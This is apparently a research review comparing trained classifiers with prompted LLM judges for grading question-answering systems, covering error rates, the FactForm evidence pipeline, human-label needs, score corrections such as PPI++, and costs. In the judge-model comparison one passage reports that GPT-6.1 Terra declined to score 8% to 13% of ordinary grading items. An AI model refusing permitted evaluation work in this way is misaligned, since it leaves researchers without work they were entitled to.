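| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.921 |
| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
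| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

The three LLM judges saw only the references. They and FactForm all used the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reasoned before it answered.

BEM and PEDANTS rejected correct answers about as often as the LLM judges did. They performed worse almost entirely because they gave wrong answers much higher scores than the judges did. Even containment had a lower balanced error than either classifier.

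The balanced errors use raw scores, which probably makes the classifiers look somewhat worse than they are. A classifier that gave 0.4 to every wrong answer would have a lenient error of 0.4, although it would reject them all at the usual cutoff of 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, and by that measure both classifiers are slightly ahead of containment but still behind every LLM judge.

The judges were strict mainly because their references were incomplete, and their prompts told them to use only the evidence supplied. In the researchers' development data, a judge that answered "correct" or "incorrect" made 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones in 624 answers.

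### How FactForm uses evidence

FactForm trusts a match with a reference and looks for evidence when there is none. It grades an answer in four steps:

1. An LLM reads the question, without the answer, and writes up to three Wikipedia search queries. A program collects about 4,000 characters of the most relevant passages.
2. A second call turns the passages into a short factual note, or reports that they don't settle the question.
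3. The judge receives the question, references, note and answer, and fills in its form. Besides the answer's relation to the references, the form records whether the answer commits to one thing and, if the note doesn't help, what the judge itself knows.
4. A program turns the form and the judge's probability estimate into a score. If the answer differs from every reference and the note doesn't help, the judge's own knowledge decides, with 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect".

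Because the search doesn't use the answer being evaluated, a wrong answer can't bias the results towards pages that seem to support it, and one note can be used for every system's answer to the same question. The notes contained the needed facts for 786 of the 998 questions.

The notes can also be wrong or too loosely worded. About 81% of the answers that a note supported were correct. One system answered "9" when asked which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale. The reference was 8, but the note gave the range for gales as forces 8 and 9, so FactForm accepted the answer. The annotators accepted "New Zealand Cricket" as the team nicknamed the Black Caps, but FactForm rejected it because it treated the name as referring to something other than the national side.

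### What the evidence and the form each contribute

Feng and colleagues removed parts of FactForm one at a time, and also gave its notes to the plain LLM judges.

| Version | Balanced error | Strict error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactForm | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.985 |
| Form score without the probability estimate | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.949 |
| Probability estimate alone | 0.080 | 0.094 | 0.987 |
| Form without the note | 0.087 | 0.115 | 0.974 |
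| Note without the form | 0.092 | 0.114 | 0.979 |
| Five-point judge, with the note | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0.963 |
| Correct-or-incorrect judge, with the note | 0.095 | 0.184 | 0.909 |

Removing the note raises the balanced error by 0.010, and removing the form raises it by 0.015. Adding the note to the plain judges lowers their balanced error by 0.017 to 0.019. The probability estimate hardly affects the error, but it improves the AUC by separating answers that would otherwise get identical scores.

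Even without a note, FactForm was clearly better than the plain judges. The form may not account for all of that lead, because FactForm's judge is allowed to fall back on its own knowledge and the plain judges are not.

FactForm's advantage comes entirely from answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect. On those, its balanced error was 0.156, compared with 0.316 to 0.346 for the plain judges. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the correct-or-incorrect judge had a lower error than FactForm, 0.192 compared with 0.244. About 96% of these answers are actually correct, so the comparison depends on few wrong ones, but the same judge also had a lower error on a separate set from the development data, 0.046 compared with 0.069. When the references are complete and current, it is hard to do better than checking answers against them.

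FactForm's lead would probably be smaller on the full EVOUNA dataset, where by a rough estimate the references miss only 10% of the correct answers, compared with about 22% in this sample.

FactForm's lead also depends on the judge model. The researchers repeated the grading with GPT-6.1 Terra, which declined to score 8% to 13% of the answers under the plain judges' prompts. On the 285 labelled answers that every version scored, the plain judges had balanced errors of 0.050 to 0.051 and FactForm had 0.071. The differences are small enough to be chance, but FactForm showed no accuracy advantage with this model. It still ranked answers better than the plain judges did. With DeepSeek, two runs of FactForm cost about a third of a cent per answer, roughly four times as much as two runs of a plain judge.

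### When grading errors change a decision

Developers also use correctness labels to decide how far to trust a system's stated confidence. They may fit several rules that adjust the confidence, then keep the one with the lowest Brier score, the mean squared difference between the adjusted confidence and the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

In a pilot study of 141 answers, Feng and colleagues found that the choice of confidence rules can depend on the evaluator. The chosen rules looked 0.239 better than the system's raw confidence under exact-match labels, but were 0.103 worse under human labels for the same answers. If the system gave only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, those rules would withhold 57 more correct answers per 100 and 8 more wrong ones.

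For two rules $a$ and $b$, let $\Delta_Y$ be the difference between their Brier scores under human labels $Y_i$, and $\Delta_s$ the difference under an evaluator's scores $s_i$. With $p_{ai}$ and $p_{bi}$ for the two confidences in answer $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight,

$$\Delta_s - \Delta_Y = -2\sum_i w_i\,(p_{ai} - p_{bi})(s_i - Y_i)$$

A grading error therefore has an effect only where the two rules differ, and there, rejecting a correct answer favours the less confident rule. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so every error that had an effect favoured the less confident rule.

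The small classifiers did about as well as the LLM judges for this purpose. On the full pilot set of 193 answers, BEM, PEDANTS and all three judges led to the same choice as the human labels, which was raw confidence. On 144 answers to new questions, all five led to an adjusted rule that was slightly worse than raw confidence. FactForm led to the correct choice both times, but the researchers had used those answers to develop it. On the 998 EVOUNA answers, all six evaluators led to the same choice, which was slightly worse than the best one.

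The pilot's large effect may not be typical either. On the new questions, the rule chosen with exact-match labels was only 0.017 worse than raw confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Old classifiers against new language models

BEM and PEDANTS are small classifiers from 2022 and 2024, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a large reasoning model from 2026, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether training or prompting works better. The classifiers were also trained mostly on short answers with reference-based labels, while many of EVOUNA's answers are long and the new labels are fact-based. Feng and colleagues used both classifiers as released, without retraining them.

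*Large language models-based metric for generative question answering systems* (Abdel Azim, Waheed and Mohammed, 2025) has the same problem. It compares LERC with Mixtral 8x7B, an open LLM with roughly 400 times as many parameters. Mixtral received a zero-shot prompt and scored answers from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | LERC's correlation with human scores | Mixtral's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.738 | 0.884 |
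| MCScript | 0.694 | 0.795 |
| CosmosQA | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Quoref | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| MS MARCO | 0.601 | 0.691 |
| AVSD | 0.621 | 0.749 |

On the first four datasets, which are part of MOCHA, LERC averages 0.75 and Mixtral 0.81. (The paper reports 0.744 and 0.822, which don't match its own columns, and gives 0.882 for Mixtral in the text.) Mixtral has a large lead on two of the four and no lead on the other two. It also did better on MS MARCO and AVSD, which were not used to train LERC. On MOCHA's hand-written pairs of nearly identical answers, Mixtral preferred the right answer 95% of the time and LERC 80%. Part of that gap may be due to a large model's better reading comprehension, regardless of its training as a grader.

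However, size can't explain everything. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained entailment model with 11 billion parameters, more than some of the LLM judges it was compared with. The test used 900 answers with fact-based labels, generated by three small language models. The entailment model checked whether the reference entailed the whole answer.

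The researchers gave seven LLM judges two main kinds of prompt. Judges were instructed to reject anything the reference doesn't support under the "faithfulness" prompt, but only contradictions and false specific claims under the "factual" prompt. The rates below are calculated from the published error counts.

| Evaluator | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, usual cutoff | 94% | 1% | 48% |
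| Entailment model, best possible cutoffs | 37% | 30% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 76% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 15% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 17% | 11% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 11% | 14% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B, factual prompt | 5% | 65% | 35% |

The entailment model rejected nearly every correct answer, because a short reference seldom entails a full sentence with extra detail. GPT-5.4 made almost the same mistake with the faithfulness prompt, which set the same standard. Changing the standard in the prompt cut GPT-5.4's balanced error by two-thirds, a larger difference than most between trained and prompted evaluators. Claude apparently applied the faithfulness prompt less strictly and was accurate with both prompts.

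Valjakka and colleagues checked that the difference came from the wording of the standard, since the factual prompt was also more detailed. They wrote a detailed faithfulness prompt and a brief factual one for GPT-5-mini. The brief factual prompt worked as well as the long one, and the faithfulness prompt still performed poorly with the extra detail.

Prompted judges are not reliably better than trained models. Under the factual prompt, four large commercial models had kappas of 0.60 to 0.78 with the human labels, depending on the judge and on which model wrote the answers. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters ranged from 0.22 to 0.62, while two human annotators reached 0.81. All seven judges had passed a simple check that they could follow the rule, so the small ones seem to have struggled with real answers rather than with the rule.

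### Prompting and fine-tuning the same model

A fairer test would prompt one copy of a model, fine-tune another, and have both grade the same answers. Miyaji, Moulin and colleagues come close to this design in *Evaluating RAG-based QA Systems*, but they don't use the same model for both graders. They built two systems that search a consulting company's documents before answering, one with GPT-4o-mini and one with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Company experts compared the two systems' answers to 50 questions in Portuguese.

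Prometheus 2, a model fine-tuned to judge, picked the same answer as the expert 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a general LLM with graded examples in its prompt. The paper doesn't name the general LLM, so the gap could come from differences between the underlying models rather than from fine-tuning.

The sample is also very small. Some reported percentages, such as 73.3%, are impossible with 50 questions, so some comparisons must have covered fewer. The experts preferred Gemini's answer 75% of the time, so a judge that always chose Gemini would have agreed with them almost as often as Prometheus 2 did. When Prometheus 2 graded answers one at a time from 1 to 5, its kappa with the experts was only 0.25.

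Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting*, compared the same models before and after training. The models graded students' short answers by deciding whether each response showed that the student understood each of several listed concepts. Subject experts supplied the labels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 148 examples from 42 lessons, then tested them on 220 responses from three other lessons. The original and fine-tuned versions of each model could also receive graded examples in the prompt.

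| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 81.2% | 0.936 | 0.550 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 78.9% | 0.749 | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58.7% | 0.493 | 0.106 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 57.1% | 0.459 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with synthetic examples added | 72.1% | 0.663 | 0.650 | 0.653 |

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's F1, which Walsh and colleagues count as a win, but lowered its accuracy. Here precision is the share of concepts accepted by the model that the experts also accepted, and recall is the share of concepts accepted by the experts that the model also accepted. The scores imply that fine-tuning cut the strict error from 45% to 26% and raised the lenient error from about 2% to roughly 18%. The balanced error fell by only about two points, so fine-tuning mostly made the model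 give credit more readily.

Results also varied by lesson. On an electronics lesson, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini started well below the prompted version and caught up only when its prompt contained many graded examples. The fine-tuned model gained most on lessons about military leadership and suicide prevention, where the experts' standards are harder to guess from general knowledge.

Llama improved much more, but it started from a very low score. Before fine-tuning, it rejected almost every answer and sometimes failed to stop generating text, so some of its gain comes from learning to produce a usable verdict in the required format.

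Training improves evaluators most when they check long answers against references. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to make CompassVerifier, which raised its accuracy on VerifierBench's knowledge questions from 55.8% to 92.8%. These questions are the part of VerifierBench most like ordinary QA, but the benchmark selects hard cases, which exaggerates the gain.

Their results on the hard part of VerifyBench, which other researchers built, are better evidence. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 65.4% to 88.1%, and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 78.8% to 89.7%. The larger model gained about half as much, probably because it was better at the task before training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-0.6B gained about 20 points on benchmarks outside its training data.

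High scores after fine-tuning can also come from a shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested this on a different task, in which a judge must find the step where an AI agent went wrong. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 51.4% to nearly 100% on held-out tasks. It then changed where the agent's written reasoning stopped, without changing the faulty step, and the fine-tuned judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while the untuned Qwen3-8B's fell by 4.5. The fine-tuned judges had evidently learned to use the point where the reasoning ended, which happened to reveal the answer in that dataset. Testing on held-out examples from the same dataset can't expose such a shortcut, because it works on those examples too.

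None of these same-model studies uses short factual answers with fact-based human labels, as the 2023 and 2026 comparisons with BEM do, and none tests a current large model before and after fine-tuning.

### The head-to-head results

The table lists the trained evaluator's result first in each pair. Prompted models win all three comparisons that use fact-based labels, but the trained evaluators in those comparisons were either old classifiers or a model trained for general entailment. Among trained evaluators, verifiers that check answers against a reference win most clearly.

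| Study | Year | Labels | Trained evaluator | Prompted evaluator | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamalloo and colleagues | 2023 | Fact-based | BEM | InstructGPT | Tau 0.70, 0.75 | Prompted, narrowly |
| Li and colleagues, *Jeopardy!* answers | 2024 | Show's experts | PEDANTS's predecessor | GPT-4 | Agreement 46.4%, 53.2% | Prompted, but near chance |
| Thakur and colleagues | 2024 | Reference-based | JudgeLM 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | Balanced error 16%, 6.5% | Prompted |
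| Huang and colleagues, HaluEval-QA | 2024 | Made-up answers marked in the dataset | Auto-J | GPT-4 | Accuracy 58.3%, 72.5% | Prompted |
| Yao and Barbosa | 2024 | Reference-based | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, entailment tests | Accuracy 92.3%, 90.2% | Trained |
| Abdel Azim and colleagues | 2025 | Reference-based, 1 to 5 | LERC | Mixtral 8x7B | Correlation 0.75, 0.81 | Prompted |
| Balamurali and Cheng | 2025 | Reference-based | DeBERTa entailment with string matching | GPT-4o, no reasoning | Accuracy 84.5%, 83.6% | About level |
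| Chen and colleagues, new benchmarks | 2025 | Reference-based | xVerify 7B | GPT-4o | Accuracy 96.4%, 96.2% | About level |
| Liu and colleagues, hard part of VerifyBench | 2025 | Reference-based | CompassVerifier 7B | Qwen2.5-7B (same base) | Accuracy 88.1%, 65.4% | Trained |
| Miyaji and colleagues | 2025 | Experts' preferences | Prometheus 2 | Unnamed LLM with examples | Agreement 80%, 60% | Trained, on a tiny sample |
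| Walsh and colleagues | 2025 | Experts' verdicts on listed concepts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini (same base) | F1 0.735, 0.681; accuracy 78.9%, 81.2% | Depends on the measure |
| Walsh and colleagues | 2025 | Experts' verdicts on listed concepts | Llama 3.1 8B, synthetic data added | Llama 3.1 8B (same base) | F1 0.653, 0.165 | Trained |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, new benchmarks | 2026 | Reference-based, from an LLM | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B (same base) | Agreement 89.3%, 69.7% | Trained |
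| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, new benchmarks | 2026 | Reference-based, from an LLM | EuroBERT | Qwen3-14B | Agreement 92.8%, 92.9% | About level |
| *AutoVerifier*, hard part of VerifyBench | 2026 | Reference-based | CoSineVerifier-4B, with tools | GPT-5.4-Mini | Accuracy 91.9%, 90.3% | Trained, narrowly |
| Feng and colleagues | 2026 | Fact-based | PEDANTS (better than BEM) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, references only | Balanced error 0.241, 0.112 | Prompted |
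| Valjakka and colleagues | 2026 | Fact-based | T5-11B entailment, best cutoffs | GPT-5.4, factual prompt | Balanced error 34%, 13% | Prompted |

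## How many human labels each approach needs, and what to use them for

A prompted judge can grade answers without any human labels, but nobody knows how good its verdicts are until people have graded some of the same answers. Prompting removes the need for training labels, but human labels still have three other uses.

| Use of labels | Trained evaluator | Prompted judge | Typical quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
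| Training the weights | Yes | No | A few hundred to tens of thousands |
| Tuning | A cutoff | A prompt | 128 to 540 |
| Checking agreement | Yes | Yes | About 400 for each kind of answer |
| Correcting the final score | Yes | Yes | At least 30 per system, several hundred for a precise score |

Labels used to tune a judge can't also be used to check it, because a prompt chosen to fit certain answers will look better on those answers than on others. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, applies this rule even to a developer who reads a few disagreements and rewords the prompt by hand. The same labels can be used both to check the judge and to correct its results, as long as the developer doesn't change the judge after seeing them.

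### Training the weights

BEM was trained on 9,090 human labels, while Walsh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 148. Published learning curves for answer graders are scarce. *Train After You Measure* (2026) reports a learning curve for a related task, in which language models learned to sort items for one user, for example by urgency and whether they needed a reply. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 0.8 billion parameters.

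| Training labels | Urgency | Needs a reply | Is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1% | 83.7% | 61.5% |
| 50 | 79.3% | 88.9% | 53.7% |
| 100 | 81.9% | 88.1% | 78.5% |
| 200 | 84.4% | 88.9% | 83.0% |
| 400 | 86.3% | 88.1% | 88.5% |
| All | 85.2% | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| Always giving the commonest label | 79.3% | 88.1% | 71.9% |

With 50 labels, the model did no better on urgency than a program that always gives the most common label, and it did much worse on noise. Nearly all the improvement on both decisions came within the first 400 labels. A model five times the size needed about as many labels, and with 400 it was slightly less accurate on both.

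Accuracy also makes the early results look better than they are. At 100 labels, the urgency model's macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, was only 0.38, so it had learned little about the rarer levels of urgency. A grader can have the same problem. If a system gets 90% of questions right, 100 randomly chosen answers include only about ten wrong ones to learn from.

*Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) measured how many labels a small trained model needs to match a prompted general model. It needed 100 on average across eight tasks, or 200 to 300 after allowing for variation between training runs. Tasks with only two classes, like grading answers as correct or incorrect, needed significantly more. The general models in that study are now old, so matching a current one probably takes even more labels.

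Labels from similar questions can partly make up for a shortage. *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy* (Agarwal, Moghimi and Haudek, 2025) studied 2,861 students' answers to three related questions about a DNA mutation. It trained a grader on answers to similar questions, such as those an instructor set in earlier years. The grader beat prompted models up to GPT-4o by more than 10 to 20% in some cases, even when the prompts included model answers. Human graders agreed only 80% of the time, which suggests that the grading standard was hard to guess from general knowledge.

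### Tuning a prompt

In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) had two graduate students label 1,280 answers to trivia and arithmetic questions, then used DSPy, a program that optimizes prompts, to improve a GPT-4o grader. DSPy used 64 of the labelled answers to build prompts and another 64 to compare 20 candidate prompts.

That left 1,152 labels for the check. The final method agreed with people on 94% of these answers, but it used GPT-4o only for names and other text, and hand-written rules for numbers. The large check was useful because 64 answers are too few to compare 20 prompts reliably. If a prompt's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on 64 answers has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the winning prompt's score was probably somewhat inflated by chance.

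Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, used more labels for tuning and fewer for the check. Their judge scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully a sentence expressed structured data. They tuned its prompt on 540 labelled items using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, then tested it on 108 others. DeepSeek's agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, fell from 0.555 on the tuning items to 0.350 on the test items. Kimi K3, given the same prompt, stayed at 0.71.

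Kochelka and colleagues suspect that the prompt had overfitted to DeepSeek's behaviour on the tuning items. However, DeepSeek's exact agreement fell only from 54.8% to 48.1%, which could be chance with 108 items. The choice of judge still clearly mattered, since the effect they were studying appeared three to four times as large with DeepSeek as the judge as it did with Kimi.

A developer can also keep the prompt unchanged and fit a statistical adjustment to the judge's scores. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) does this with 20 to 320 human labels, partly because fine-tuning is difficult with so few.

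### Checking agreement

The number of labels needed for a check depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If the evaluator and people agree on a share $p$ of answers, a random sample of $n$ answers gives an estimate that is within $h$ of $p$ about 95% of the time when

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

Estimating 90% agreement to within 3 points takes $3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0009$, or about 384 labels. Estimating it to within 5 points takes about 138, and to within 1 point nearly 3,500. These figures assume that each answer is to a different question.

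In Feng and colleagues' study, one annotator took 415 minutes to check 400 answers against the facts, and the other took 670. At those rates, one person would need roughly seven to eleven hours to produce 384 labels.

Those labels measure each kind of error less precisely. If 80% of the sampled answers are correct, the sample has about 307 correct answers and 77 wrong ones. It can estimate a strict error rate of 10% to within about 3 points, but a lenient error rate of 10% only to within about 7.

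A small sample of human labels can leave a judge's error rate uncertain. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), human annotators compared their own verdicts with Gemini 2.0 Flash's on 57 answers and found 8 false negatives and 1 false positive. The paper also reports precisions of 70.37% for correct answers and 96.67% for incorrect ones, but these match the error counts only if they are recalls. In that case, the judge wrongly rejected 8 of 27 correct answers (30%), and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 48%. If the percentages are precisions, the false negative and false positive counts are swapped, and the judge is too lenient rather than too strict.

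Choosing carefully which answers people label can make a given number of labels more informative. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) runs the judge on every answer, then collects more human ratings for the types of answer where the judge is hardest to predict. *Metric Match* (2026) has other language models grade all the answers, then has people label a subset on which the judge agrees with those models about as often as it does overall. This second method works only if agreement between models is a good guide to agreement with people.

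### Why a new domain needs a new check

*I understand why I got this grade* (2024) tested trained graders on engineering students' short answers. A fine-tuned Mistral model correctly graded 75.4% of new answers to questions from its training data, but only 58.7% of answers to new questions. Always choosing the most common grade would have been correct about 40% of the time.

Prompted judges use no training questions, but their accuracy still varies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested two judges on answers to maths and biology exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The table gives 1 minus the sum of the strict and lenient error rates, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

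| Subject | Judge | On Gemma 3 12B's answers | On Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

As a judge, Gemma 4 31B could barely tell Gemma 3's right biology answers from the wrong ones, and checking it on maths would not have revealed this. It did far better on Qwen's answers to the same questions, so a check on one system's answers may not hold for another's. These judges were much less accurate than the reference-based judges in Feng and colleagues' comparison, and a stronger judge with good references would probably vary less across subjects and systems.

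### Correcting the final score

If the two error rates are known, it is possible to correct a system's score for them. Solving the earlier equation for the true share of correct answers gives

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - \text{lenient error}}{1 - \text{strict error} - \text{lenient error}}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

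Suppose that 73.9% of a system's answers are correct. The correct-or-incorrect judge in Feng and colleagues' comparison, with a strict error of 0.198 and a lenient error of 0.027, would report

$$0.739 \times 0.802 + 0.261 \times 0.027 = 0.600$$

BEM, with a strict error of 0.153 and a lenient error of 0.395, would report

$$0.739 \times 0.847 + 0.261 \times 0.395 = 0.729$$

BEM's score is only one point too low, while the judge's is 14 points too low. But BEM misjudges more of the answers, 21.6% compared with the judge's 15.3%. Its score is nearly right because it accepts almost as many wrong answers as it rejects correct ones.

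The balance holds only near this accuracy. BEM would score a system that gets 50% right at 62% and one that gets 90% right at 80%, shrinking a 40-point gap to 18 points. The judge would score them at 41% and 72%, a gap of 31 points. The formula corrects for both evaluators' errors. It gives $(0.600 - 0.027)/0.775$ for the judge and $(0.729 - 0.395)/0.452$ for BEM, and both come to 73.9%.

These numbers are only an illustration, because the error rates come from a stratified sample and, for BEM, from raw scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The formula corrects only the total, so 15.3% of the judge's individual verdicts are still wrong.

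In practice, the error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. If the evaluator grades $n$ answers and people have labelled $m_1$ correct answers and $m_0$ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score $\hat\theta$ is roughly

$$\frac{\dfrac{y(1-y)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{l(1-l)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(1-s-l)^2}$$

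where $y$ is the share accepted, $s$ the strict error and $l$ the lenient error. The denominator makes corrections from a poor evaluator very uncertain. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected accuracy in that example is exactly zero, and the interval is short partly because it can't go below zero. If the same judge accepted 70% of answers, 200 labels would give an interval about 16 points wide.

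Sometimes it is better to ignore the evaluator and average the human labels. When the strict and lenient error rates are equal, this correction can beat the human labels alone only if each rate is below about 15%, even with unlimited judged answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to help on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

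### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead uses the same labels to measure how far the evaluator's average is from the human average, then adjusts the evaluator's average on the unlabelled answers by that difference. If people accept 296 of 400 labelled answers and the evaluator accepts 240, the evaluator's average is 14 percentage points too low. If it accepts 60% of the unlabelled answers, the PPI estimate is 74%.

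PPI++ adds a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the evaluator counts:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of labelled answers that people accepted, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the shares the evaluator accepted in each group. If the evaluator is useless, the best $\lambda$ is near zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

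Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with human labels for 400 answers sampled at random from 10,000. It treats BEM's error rates as if they came from yes-or-no verdicts.

| Method | 95% interval, judge | 95% interval, BEM | Main assumption |
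|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.3 points | ±4.3 points | The labelled answers are a random sample |
| Error-rate correction | ±4.6 points | ±8.8 points | Error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled answers |
| PPI | ±3.7 points | ±4.6 points | The labelled answers are a random sample |
| PPI++ | ±3.2 points | ±3.9 points | The labelled answers are a random sample |

With PPI++, combining 400 human labels with the judge's verdicts gives an estimate about as precise as 745 human labels alone would give. With BEM's verdicts, the equivalent is about 495. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that an evaluator is worth using this way if $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels, is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. In this example, $\rho^2$ is 0.48 for the judge and 0.20 for BEM.

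More verdicts from a weak judge don't make up for a lack of human labels. *The RAT* (2026) took 200 human-labelled answers to HotpotQA questions and added 500, then 5,000, graded by GPT-4o-mini. The extra answers helped little because the judge accepted too many wrong answers.

The methods' assumptions matter most when one set of labels serves several systems. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because it still works when the labelled and graded answers contain different proportions of correct answers, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for both. PPI fails in that case. But Fiedler's table shows that error rates can differ between systems, and a shared correction can then make comparisons less accurate. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting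 both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. PPI++, with separate labels for each system, ranked them correctly but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

Most versions of PPI also require developers to choose which answers to label without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings in which earlier results determine which pair of models to compare next.

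The correction is needed even when the judge's agreement with human labels is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false findings of a difference about 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a sound test. Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen labels for each system, which is a minimum for a valid interval but too few for a precise one. In the example above, 30 labels would leave an uncertainty of about 11 points either way with PPI++. A published score should come with the judge's exact version and prompt, how the labelled answers were chosen, $\rho^2$, and the correction method.

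### Running cost, speed, privacy and repeatability

The table scales measured costs and times up to a million answers. The figures for the small classifiers, GPT-4 and crowdworkers come from Li and colleagues' 2024 study.

| Evaluator | Charge per million answers | Time per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' logistic regression | None | 23 minutes, no GPU |
| RoBERTa | None, but needs a GPU | 18 hours |
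| GPT-4, 2024 | About $880 | 8 days at the measured speed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge, two runs | About $800 | – |
| FactForm, two runs | About $3,400 | – |
| Crowdworkers, one label each | About $25,000 | – |
| Volunteers checking facts, one label each | None | 17,000 to 28,000 working hours |

Feng and colleagues' judge cost $0.0008 per answer for two runs, or about $400 per million answers for a single run. That is less than half of what GPT-4 cost in 2024, even though the newer model reasons before it answers. Two runs on a benchmark of 1,000 questions cost 80 cents, so the human labels are usually the main expense. Hosted judges can also grade many answers at once, which makes them faster than the GPT-4 time in the table suggests.

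Privacy depends on where the model runs, not on whether it is trained or prompted. Using a hosted judge means sending every question, reference and candidate answer to its provider, which may rule it out for medical records or an unpublished benchmark. BEM, fine-tuned verifiers and open LLMs can all run on the developer's own machines.

BEM and PEDANTS gave identical scores when Feng and colleagues ran them twice. The correct-or-incorrect judge's scores differed by 0.018 on average between runs, which means its yes-or-no verdict changed on about 18 of 998 answers. Among the answers both scored, the judge's first run differed from GPT-6.1 Terra's verdicts by 0.026 on average, so changing the model made only slightly more difference than running it again. The researchers also recorded the identifier that comes with each response to check whether DeepSeek's provider had changed the model during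 the study, and the identifier stayed the same throughout.

### What each approach requires in three situations

A fixed benchmark tests each new system with the same questions and references. A prompted judge for such a benchmark needs perhaps 130 labels for tuning and about 400 for the first check. An existing classifier or verifier needs the same check, and training a new one takes hundreds or thousands more labels. Both approaches need new labels when systems begin to write differently. If two systems are only a few points apart, each also needs its own labels, because a shared correction could reverse their order.

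In a new domain with about 200 labels, prompting is usually the better choice. A developer can use 50 labels to adjust the prompt and keep 150 to check it, which is enough to estimate 90% agreement to within about 5 points. Training a classifier could easily use all 200 and leave none for the check. Training makes more sense if labels already exist for similar questions, or if instructions and a few examples aren't enough to make a prompted judge match the experts' standard. If the judge's $\rho^2$ is below 0.2, it is better to report the average of the human labels alone.

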